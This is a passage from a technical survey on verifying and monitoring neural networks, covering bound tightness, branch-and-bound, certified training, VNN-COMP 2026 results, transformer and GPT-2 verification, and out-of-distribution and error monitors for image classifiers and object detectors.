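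ReGA is easier to inspect than a neural classifier because one can see which state or transition lowered a score. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not be able to tell what a cluster means. *ProbGuard* (2025) avoids this problem for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, by building its Markov chain from observable true-or-false conditions, so every state has a plain meaning. However, someone has to choose suitable conditions for each area of use, and the chain models what the agent does rather than what happens inside the network.

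## Whether the bounds stay tight enough on large networks

Cheng and colleagues turned to monitoring partly because verification did not scale to large networks. Researchers who prefer proofs agree that a single pass with intervals or straight lines gives loose bounds on a deep network, so they tighten the bounds, split hard queries into easier cases, and train networks so that proofs succeed. An annual competition has tested the resulting tools since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

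### How the error grows with depth

Intervals lose precision even where no ReLU neuron switches between on and off. Take two values x and y between −1 and 1, and a layer that replaces them with x + y and x − y. (Suitable constants can keep every neuron on, so that ReLU changes nothing.) Both new values lie between −2 and 2, and the intervals are exact. A second layer of the same kind computes

(x + y) + (x − y) = 2x and (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y

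These also lie between −2 and 2. But interval analysis does not track that both incoming values depend on the same x and y, so it gives −4 to 4. Each further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the computed one. The computed range is 32 times as wide as the true one after ten layers, and about 1,000 times as wide after twenty.

Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact on this example because they keep x and y as unknowns until the end. They lose precision only at ReLU neurons whose range, from l to u, crosses zero. The gap between ReLU and the straight line above it is largest at zero, where it equals −u·l/(u − l). Widening the range from between −2 and 2 to between −4 and 4 doubles this gap from 1 to 2. Loose bounds in one layer therefore cause larger gaps in the next and make more ranges cross zero. The weights of later layers can also magnify the accumulated error.

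### What the limit theorems prove

DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN handle one neuron at a time, enclosing its graph in a convex shape (one without dents or holes). The tightest such shape for a ReLU neuron is the full triangle, which keeps both of the lower edges that DeepPoly has to choose between. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that no method of this family can give tighter bounds than using the tightest shape for every neuron. They then spent more than 22 years of processor time computing these best bounds for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bounds hardly narrowed the gap between the robustness that faster methods could prove and the robustness that attacks had failed to break.

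The theorem covers every method in the family, but the size of the gap has been measured only on particular networks. On the toy network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with inputs between −1 and 1, full triangles and DeepPoly both give an upper bound of 3, while the true maximum is 2. The barrier does not apply to methods that describe several neurons jointly or split neurons into cases.

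In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove stronger results for plain intervals. They show that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. For any radius α below 1, they also construct a set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no network with a single hidden layer can provably classify robustly at radius α with intervals. The number of points needed grows in proportion to 1/α.

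An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), proves a theorem that seems to conflict with this one. For every continuous function on a bounded region and every error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function, and interval analysis of that network gives the function's range on any box to within δ. The two theorems are compatible because δ can be arbitrarily small but not zero. If a specification leaves room for a small error, some network satisfies it in a way that can be proved with intervals, so the unprovable specifications must be those that leave too little room.

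The toy network illustrates why the choice of network matters. The function it computes can also be written as

N(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1)

A network with a unit that takes the maximum of these four terms has the same outputs. Each term is at most 2, so one interval pass gives the exact range of 0 to 2, whereas the same pass on the original network gives 0 to 4. However, the positive theorem only shows that a suitable network exists. Its construction places small bumps on a grid over the input space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network for images.

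### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound combines fast bounds with the exact case analysis that works for small networks:

1. Compute a bound for the whole input set, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
3. If neither step settles the query, choose a neuron whose range crosses zero and create two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
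4. Treat each case in the same way, and drop it once its bound proves the property.

Suppose the claim is that the toy network never exceeds 2.5. Without splitting, the linear bound is 3, so the first step fails. There is no counterexample to find, since the claim is true. Splitting the first neuron gives two cases:

- First neuron off: it contributes 0 and the second neuron is at most 2, so N ≤ 2.
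- First neuron on: it contributes exactly x1 + x2, and the second is at most 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1. The total is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can still reach 3.

The first case is finished, but the second needs another split:

- First on, second off: N = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
- Both on: N = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

The highest bound among the finished cases is 2, which is the true maximum. The analysis needed three cases instead of four because the second neuron's state did not matter when the first was off.

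As in exact verification, case splitting can produce up to 2^n cases for n neurons whose ranges cross zero. A tool can settle a query on a large network only if its bounds are tight enough to rule out most of these cases early, so case splitting makes tight bounds more valuable.

The tool that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, adjusts its bounds while it searches. The line y = α·x lies below ReLU for any slope α from 0 to 1, but DeepPoly allows only 0 or 1. α,β-CROWN tunes α for each neuron by following gradients, as in network training. A second set of numbers, β, is used to tighten the bounds after a split. If a neuron is on, its sum z is not negative, so adding β·z to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0. The added term lowers the bound at points where z is negative, which lie outside the case but are still included in a simple maximum over the whole input box.

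Tools can also split the inputs, as in the earlier example of cutting the range of x2. PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs for small networks and ReLU neurons for larger ones.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training aims to produce networks that are easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the error in a network's scores for each training image. Certified training instead runs an abstract interpretation, often with plain intervals, on all inputs within ε of the image, and reduces the error for the worst scores in the resulting ranges. If the right class's score lies between 1 and 3 and a rival's between 2 and 4, the training calculates the error as if the scores were 1 and 4. Over many steps, this pushes the two ranges apart.

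The bounds are looser than the network's real behaviour, so this training also penalises networks that are robust but hard to prove robust. The usual result is lower accuracy. A recent method, MTL-IBP, lets the engineer choose a compromise by minimising

(1 − w)·(error under attack) + w·(error for the worst interval scores)

with a weight w between 0 and 1. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers in this way. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

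| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

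For comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Chee and colleagues compressed had an accuracy of 93.6%. Obtaining proofs for changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range, therefore lowers accuracy by about 36 percentage points, and the proofs cover only about a third of the images. Few engineers would accept that for a product. For changes of up to 2/255, accuracy falls by about 8 to 10 points, which might be acceptable where a wrong answer is dangerous.

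The queries that timed out also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the true share of robust and correct images could be from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide network and from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may be more robust, but the verification results cannot establish this.

### What the tools solved in 2026

Each query in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool settles it by proving the property or producing a counterexample. Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and the regular track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of all queries came from one benchmark with a sentence classifier of about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. It settled 91% of the queries in the other benchmarks.

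Progress is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks. In 2019, Marabou solved 58 of 90 queries using the loop of Elboher and colleagues, with up to 20 hours for each query. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries in a benchmark on these networks within 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. The two tests used different queries, and faster hardware accounts for some of the gain.

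The following table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in largest network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, binary network | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
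| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every query on the largest network but left more than a third unsettled on the smallest image network. Difficulty also depends on the kind of query. The VGG16 queries range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can already verify. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 queries of mixed difficulty that Kaulen chose from his six networks.

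A verifier may prove few properties because the network is not robust, rather than because the bounds are loose. One benchmark uses networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained in three different ways. α,β-CROWN settled 152 of the benchmark's 180 queries, and 127 of those answers were counterexamples, which show that the network was not robust on those inputs.

The six highest-ranked tools all rely on abstractions of values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck combine linear bounds with case splitting, PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, and NNV uses star sets, which are related to zonotopes. NeuralSAT uses a search method from logic solvers and rules out cases by abstraction. Merging neurons into a smaller network appears in none of the thirteen tool descriptions, so structural abstraction appears to play no part in the current state of the art.

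Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without case splitting. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that many of α,β-CROWN's proofs depend on splitting.

The field has also grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the 2025 final ranking had seven tools and the regular track had 16 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year as well. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was a newcomer that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck settled 3,108 queries, and the organisers found no wrong answers.

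### Wrong answers from verification tools

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, many caused by a bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often a tool declared a false property to be true.

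False proofs can also go unnoticed. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample if the network violates the property on that input. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points. To catch such proofs, one benchmark includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN made its only recorded error on that benchmark.

On a vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next best tool proved only 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed almost every query with a counterexample, so it would reveal few false proofs. On another benchmark, with eight false properties, ACT gave seven wrong answers. Its perfect score on the vision transformers is therefore weak evidence of better bounds. Proofs that a separate program can check would resolve such doubts, and Ladner and colleagues name them as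 a long-term goal.

### Tighter bounds for attention

Transformers are difficult for these methods because of their attention layers. Each token, such as a piece of text or a patch of an image, has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The layer scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding the results. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. The analysis must therefore bound products of two uncertain numbers, as well as softmax, which links all the tokens.

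Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on the products. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is never more than q and never more than k, so either can serve as an upper bound. An earlier method, from *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), always uses q here. That is exact at q = 0, k = 1, but at q = 1, k = 0 it gives 1 instead of 0. The smaller of the two would be better everywhere, but it is not a linear function. It can, however, be written with a ReLU:

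min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line α·(q − k) gives the linear bound

q·k ≤ (1 − α)·q + α·k

This is valid for every α from 0 to 1, so a tool can tune α as it would for an ordinary ReLU neuron. One version of the new method sets α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule, and the other searches for the best value.

The search and the simple rule were tested on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The models had one to six layers and included two versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each query, one word's numerical representation could change by up to ε, and the aim was to prove the largest possible ε. Neither method gained much over the earlier one on one-layer models. On six-layer models, in the best cases, the search proved values of ε 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did, and the simple rule 1.8 times. On the film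 reviews, the search took an average of 974 seconds for a six-layer model, compared with 11 for the earlier method and 13 for the simple rule.

Even a larger ε may mean little in practice for text. Liu, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge that the region around a word's representation may contain few real words. A proof could therefore cover infinitely many points that no sentence can produce while missing a common synonym just outside the region.

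Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, take on the other difficulty, softmax. Suppose three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, and each score lies between 0 and ln 2. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which gives a number y_j between 1 and 2, and divides it by the total. The question is how low the weighted average can fall:

(0·y1 + 1·y2 + 2·y3)/(y1 + y2 + y3)

The minimum occurs when each y is either 1 or 2, which leaves eight combinations. They prove that one only has to check those in which the tokens with the lowest values get the high scores:

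- y = (1, 1, 1) gives 1.
- y = (2, 1, 1) gives 0.75.
- y = (2, 2, 1) gives 0.8.
- y = (2, 2, 2) gives 1.

The exact minimum is 0.75. Bounding each weight separately would give only 0.6, because it ignores that the weights add up to 1. For K tokens, there are K + 1 combinations to check instead of 2^K.

In a test on small transformers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with ε = 0.03 and images cut into 16 patches, this raised the share of correctly classified images that had a proof from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits and a smaller ε of 0.02, the share rose only from 3% to 13%. All the models had a single transformer block.

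Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give tighter bounds using only the range of each score and a fixed value for each token. The remaining error must come from what those ranges leave out, such as which scores rise and fall together. Losing track of shared inputs in this way also makes intervals too wide in ordinary layers.

### From test models to language models

Analysing a large model also takes a lot of memory, and standard programs for computing linear bounds keep all the weights and coefficients on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from training large models to divide this work among several processors. This allows larger networks to fit in memory but does not by itself make the bounds tighter.

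Some recent work applies these methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small changes to the model's internal representation of a text could change the next token. The method widens its computed ranges by a safety factor. A factor of 2 eliminated the unsound results in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share certified at ε = 0.002 was 40%, down from 54% with a factor of 1.5. Finding no errors in a sample is good evidence that a factor is large enough, but it does not provide the guarantee that a sound abstraction would.

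*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) analyzes GPT-2 one layer at a time because verification tools do not yet scale to the full model. It also studies four newer models with one to two billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's input set from the values that altered sentences produce at that layer. Their bounds hold on these sets, but the paper does not prove that the sets cover every possible alteration of the sentence. Even with tighter bounds, no sound method could prove GPT-2 robust in every case, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

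Many deployed language models are larger still. The 7-billion-parameter models that ReGA monitors are about 56 times the size of GPT-2 and some 90,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers. Kimi K2, an open model released by Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. For models of this size, Rezazadeh and Davoodi point to other kinds of guarantee, such as proofs about a filter around the model, statistical statements about typical prompts, and run-time monitors. Sound methods therefore now scale to many image classifiers with a few million parameters, at least for small changes to the input, but they do not yet scale to language models.

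## Whether unfamiliar activations reveal wrong answers

Monitors assume that inputs of the same class produce similar activations in a network's late layers, and that a departure from those activations is a sign of trouble. Critics reply that a network can be wrong about familiar inputs and right about unfamiliar ones. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan say only that an unseen activation pattern is reason to suspect either a gap in the training data or a novel input. The prediction may still be right in either case.

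### Four possible outcomes

An input can be novel or familiar, and the network's answer can be wrong or right:

- Novel and wrong: the network calls a scooter a car because it has no class for scooters.
- Novel and right: the network recognises a car in snow, though its training pictures showed only dry roads.
- Familiar and wrong: the network calls an ordinary cat a dog.
- Familiar and right: the network recognises an ordinary cat.

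A monitor's detection rate is the share it rejects of the inputs it should reject, and its false-alarm rate is the share it rejects of all other inputs. Both rates depend on whether the monitor should reject novel inputs or inputs the network answers incorrectly.

In an invented example, a network classifies 10,000 pictures, 200 of them novel. Its monitor rejects 90% of the novel pictures and 5% of the familiar ones, regardless of whether the network classifies them correctly.

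| Picture | Network's answer | Pictures | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | wrong | 120 | 108 |
| Novel | right | 80 | 72 |
| Familiar | wrong | 480 | 24 |
| Familiar | right | 9,320 | 466 |

The monitor detects 90% of novel pictures, with a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar ones, but it catches only 132 of the network's 600 errors (22%). Of its 670 warnings, 538 are for correct answers. A perfect novelty detector would catch only 120 errors, because the network makes most of its mistakes on familiar pictures.

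The example assumes that mistakes on familiar pictures produce ordinary activations, which is too pessimistic for some networks. The strictest on/off monitor that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested on MNIST flagged 69% of the network's wrong answers but only 7% of its right ones, so unfamiliar patterns were a sign of error there. Most of the monitor's warnings were still for right answers, because right answers were much more common.

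### Comparisons across many monitors

Most published results on a monitor come from its inventors, who choose the datasets and settings. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that tunes monitors from the literature and compares them on the same networks. The program tests them on several kinds of novelty: distorted or noisy images, unseen objects, known objects in new surroundings, and images from a different dataset.

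The monitors differ in how they describe familiar activations. A Mahalanobis detector computes the mean m of each class and a matrix Σ that records how the neurons vary together. The distance of an activation a from the class is then

d(a)² = (a − m)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(a − m)

This method treats every class as an ellipsoid of the same shape, which may fit the real activations badly. A nearest-neighbour detector assumes no shape, but it has to store the training activations and search them to measure the distance to the nearest ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe boxes as a compromise between the two, since boxes are compact but can follow several separate clusters. The Gaussian monitor fits bell curves to neuron values. Other monitors use only the network's outputs, such as the softmax threshold and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the outputs' exponentials.

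In one test, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors for an MNIST network by random search. The aim was to reject as many CIFAR-10 photographs as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. ODIN, the fourth monitor, uses a modified softmax score. The table shows the share of images that each monitor rejected:

| Images | Boxes | Gaussian | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits (false alarms) | 9% | 29% | 3% | 17% |
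| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% | 99% | 17% | 2% |
| Clothing | 1% | 91% | 51% | 14% |
| Japanese characters | 1% | 91% | 31% | 15% |
| Digits with random noise | 9% | 29% | 8% | 19% |
| Digits altered by an attack | 16% | 76% | 63% | 13% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have about the same figure in every row. The boxes and the Gaussian monitor were no better than random at detecting noise, and the boxes were worse than random on photographs, clothing and Japanese characters. The Gaussian monitor detected most of the other novelties, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the ordinary digits.

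Boxes did much worse here than Henzinger and colleagues reported. The random search may have found a poor setting, since box monitors depend heavily on how finely one clusters the activations. The comparison is also uneven because the false-alarm rates range from 3% to 29%. It is not fully independent either, since Křetínský and Mohr, who co-wrote Monitizer, also helped invent the Gaussian monitor.

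The ranking changed when Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead. The energy monitor overtook the Gaussian monitor on noisy, blurred and rotated digits, and the box monitor did best on most kinds of distortion. On a CIFAR-10 network, the box monitor ran out of memory.

They also compared 19 monitors by AUC, where random guessing gives 50%. They excluded the box monitor because it has no single threshold to vary. No monitor scored highest in every test. GradNorm, which uses gradients, reached 89% on noisy digits but 0% on digits with inverted colours.

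Some of these differences probably come from the software. For Japanese characters, energy scored 82% and the network's largest output scored 18%, although the two quantities are almost the same (for outputs of 10 and 2, the energy score is 10.0003). The two results add up to 100%, as they would if the program had reversed one of the scores. One Mahalanobis detector scored 100% on inverted digits on a graphics processor and 12% on an ordinary processor. Azeem and colleagues traced this to tiny rounding differences that greatly changed the matrix Σ. A reversed score would not explain GradNorm's mix of good and bad results, since it would only swap them. The finding that no monitor is best in every case therefore seems safe, but the exact ranking is not reliable.

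### When novel inputs leave familiar activations

A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without keeping the information that a dog is neither. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this limits every monitor that relies on such a network. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a Mahalanobis detector reached an AUC of only 54%.

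For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues estimated the best result that any monitor of the last hidden layer could reach. They trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel activations, although a real monitor would have no novel examples to learn from. The classifier still could not separate the two fully. Even for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data, its AUC was more than five percentage points below 100% on a hard set of novel images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but a linear classifier can only divide the activations with a flat boundary. A set of boxes, or a monitor of several layers, might do better.

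The gap between this classifier and real monitors was larger, and the evidence here is more convincing. Mahalanobis detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average when it used only the directions that best separated novel images from familiar ones. But the best directions for one kind of novelty made detection worse for others, so an engineer who does not know which novelties to expect cannot choose the right directions. This would also explain why tuning mattered so much in Monitizer.

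Output scores had a similar problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, softmax, energy and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of the novel ones. One cause is that some familiar photographs show several objects, so the network has low confidence in any one label. This is a fault in novelty detection but could be useful for detecting errors, because the network is probably more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low.

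Outlier exposure, which retrains a network to be unsure about outside images, helped with most kinds of new class but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. It can therefore make a network worse at its main task, which for a car's vision system includes recognising a pedestrian in fog.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Li and colleagues doubt that monitors can detect novelty. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that detecting it would not be enough, and that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions.

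They argue in part that novelty has no clear boundary. They brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. It is unclear at which step the images become novel. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard four correct predictions for each error it caught. By contrast, a reliable label makes it clear whether a prediction is wrong.

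They then simulated a perfect novelty detector on two networks, using 27 sets of unusual images for each, including new classes, distorted images and attacks. Each test mixed unusual images with ordinary ones. In most tests with new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. With distorted images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many right answers.

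That 7% probably understates the problem, because the result depends on how common novel inputs are. The CIFAR-10 network in the brightness example is wrong on about 6% of ordinary images and on every image of a new class. Perfect novelty detection would catch 94% of the errors if half of all inputs came from new classes, but only 14% if one input in 100 did.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors developed by others. The boxes of Henzinger and colleagues had the highest detection rate for errors but not for novelty, so ranking the monitors by novelty detection did not show which was best at catching errors. A simplified version of the box monitor, with one box per class, caught 75% of the errors on average, and 68% of its warnings were correct. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the detection rate to 77% and hardly changed the share of correct warnings.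 The tests included many unusual images. Errors would be rarer in ordinary use, so a smaller share of the warnings would be correct.

Detecting novelty is still useful. Azeem and colleagues hold that one must at least recognise novel inputs, since the network's answers to them are unreliable however high its confidence. An engineer can estimate from test data how often a network fails on familiar inputs, but not how often it will fail on inputs that nobody foresaw. A novelty detector addresses the risk from unforeseen inputs, but its detection rate is a poor guide to how often the network fails on familiar ones.

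Azeem and colleagues partly accepted the criticism and, citing Guérin and colleagues, added a category for wrong predictions to Monitizer. But they filled this category with images altered by the fast gradient sign attack, so it does not measure how well a monitor catches ordinary mistakes.

### Monitors for object detection

An object detector gives a position and a class to each object it finds in an image. The number of objects varies, so the monitor has to judge each detection separately. According to *UNI-OOD*, most novelty detectors based on vision-language models still assume that an image has one main object.

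*BAM* draws boxes around the activations behind each detection and needs no change to the detector's design or training. Some of its designers later tested it against other monitors in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), but first they found mistakes in the standard test images. About 13% of the objects detected in supposedly novel images belonged to known classes, so the tests counted correct detections as failures. In one case, removing the affected images lowered the rate at which a monitor wrongly accepted "novel" objects by almost ten percentage points.

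They then built two new test sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects similar to the known classes and one with very different objects or none. They used versions of the YOLOv10 detector that they had already retrained to ignore novel objects. The table shows the share of the remaining false detections that each monitor accepted, at a threshold that accepts 95% of detections on ordinary images. Lower is better.

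| Detector's training images | Novel objects | Boxes (BAM) | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Similar | 49% | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Everyday photographs | Different | 63% | 60% | 79% | 76% |
| Street scenes | Similar | 78% | 70% | 76% | 87% |
| Street scenes | Different | 75% | 67% | 92% | 81% |

Nearest-neighbour detection was best in three rows and boxes in one, but on street scenes every monitor accepted at least two thirds of the false detections. SCALE, which beat the boxes on the standard ImageNet network, accepted at least 80% of the false detections in every row. So success in monitoring whole-image classifiers did not lead to success in monitoring object detectors.

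Wu and colleagues also counted false detections, which is closer to what Guérin and colleagues ask for. On the two test sets together, the original street-scene detector produced 1,367 false detections. Adding a nearest-neighbour monitor reduced this to 734, retraining the detector without a monitor reduced it to 218, and doing both reduced it to 127. For the retraining, they collected about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes and taught the detector to treat them as background. This lowered its accuracy on known objects by about one percentage point. Retraining therefore prevented many more false detections than the monitor removed, although adding the monitor to the retrained detector still removed some of the rest.

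On a normal road, the monitor would probably discard many more correct detections than false ones. The detector makes nearly 200,000 detections on 10,000 ordinary street images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them rejects about one per image. Some of those rejected detections will be wrong, but even on test images that Wu and colleagues had chosen to provoke false detections, the monitor removed only about one false detection for every three images.

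Another approach is to look for faulty detections directly. In *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, Yan, Li and colleagues build an abstract model from the training labels and from sequences over time, and use it to filter out abnormal detections. Such a monitor could reject a familiar object in an implausible place, even if the activations look normal.

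### Counting the errors a monitor prevents

A fair test would run the same recorded drives or flights with and without the monitor, and count both the errors it removes and the right answers it discards. The engineers would have to set the threshold beforehand, and novel inputs should be about as common as in real use. The test should also compare the monitor with a softmax threshold that rejects equally many predictions, since monitoring hidden activations is worth adding only if it catches more errors for the same number of rejections. Much of this needs no new data because, as Guérin and colleagues point out, most existing test sets have the labels needed to count errors.

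Even these counts do not measure whether a vehicle or robot becomes safer. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that good benchmark results for a model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. They recommend a design called Simplex, in which a simpler, verified controller takes over from a learned one when a monitor detects a possible problem.

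The acceptable false-alarm rate then depends on what the second controller does. If a car's camera takes 30 pictures a second and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of them, it raises 18 false alarms a minute. A car that braked at every warning would be unusable. If the car waits for five warnings in a row, most isolated false alarms will have no effect, but it will respond later to a real error. Whether that delay matters depends on the car's speed and its distance from any obstacle, which tests on separate images do not measure.

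## Whether an activation pattern can be proved to imply a class

The on/off monitor of Cheng and colleagues stores the activation patterns that accompany each class in the training data. That record does not establish that every other input with a stored pattern also receives the class. If someone could prove that it does, one abstraction would serve two purposes: a monitor could look for the pattern in a deployed network, and the proof would cover every input that produces it. For a network f, a pattern σ and a class c, the claim is

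class(f(x)) = c for every x that follows σ

An activation pattern σ may fix the state of some neurons and leave the others free. A verification tool can search for a counterexample, an input that follows σ but that the network assigns to another class.

An example in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* starts with the two hidden neurons of the toy network, a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2). A second layer computes

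p = ReLU(0.5·b − 0.2·a) and q = ReLU(0.1·a − 0.5·b)

and the network predicts class 1 if p > q and class 2 if q > p. The inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) both switch a off and b on, and both receive class 1. Every other input with this pattern does too, because p is then 0.5·b, which is positive, and q is 0. These inputs fill an infinite wedge of the plane.

The input (1, 0) switches both a and b on and also receives class 1, so a monitor would store the pattern "a on, b on" for class 1 as well. But (4, 3) produces the same pattern and receives class 2, so the pattern does not imply class 1, even though the two occur together in some data.

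### Patterns as specifications

Geng, Le and colleagues object in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) that a robustness query covers a region around a known image that contains almost no other real images. In MNIST, even the two closest images of the same digit are much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. A larger ε does not solve the problem. In one of their examples, the training image nearest to a test image of a 1 has a misclassified image at distance 0.2, closer than the test image. Any region of this shape around the training image that includes the test image therefore also includes the misclassified one.

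They propose to describe each class by a pattern instead. They run the training images of the class through the network and count how often each neuron is on. For a threshold δ, they fix a neuron as on if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, fix it as off if it is on for at most 1 − δ, and otherwise leave it free. Lowering δ fixes more neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern. Adding up their counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images gives:

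| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, each neuron in the pattern may differ from its fixed state on up to 1% of the training images. These exceptions occur on different images for different neurons, so the share of images that match the whole pattern is far below 99%.

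For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that every input that follows the pattern, anywhere in the input space, is classified as a 1. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1 (959 of 1,135), whereas the usual regions around training images cover none. With δ = 1.00, the pattern covers 99% of these images, but Marabou could exclude only two of the nine wrong classes, even when the search was limited to inputs within 0.2 of a single image.

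A tool that struggles with small regions can still prove a claim about a region this large because the activation pattern reduces the number of cases to check. If the pattern fixes a neuron as on, Marabou replaces the ReLU with the equation output = input and requires the input to be at least 0, so it never has to try the "off" case. A pattern that fixes 751 of 1,024 neurons leaves at most 2^273 on/off combinations instead of 2^1024, and the added constraints rule out many of those.

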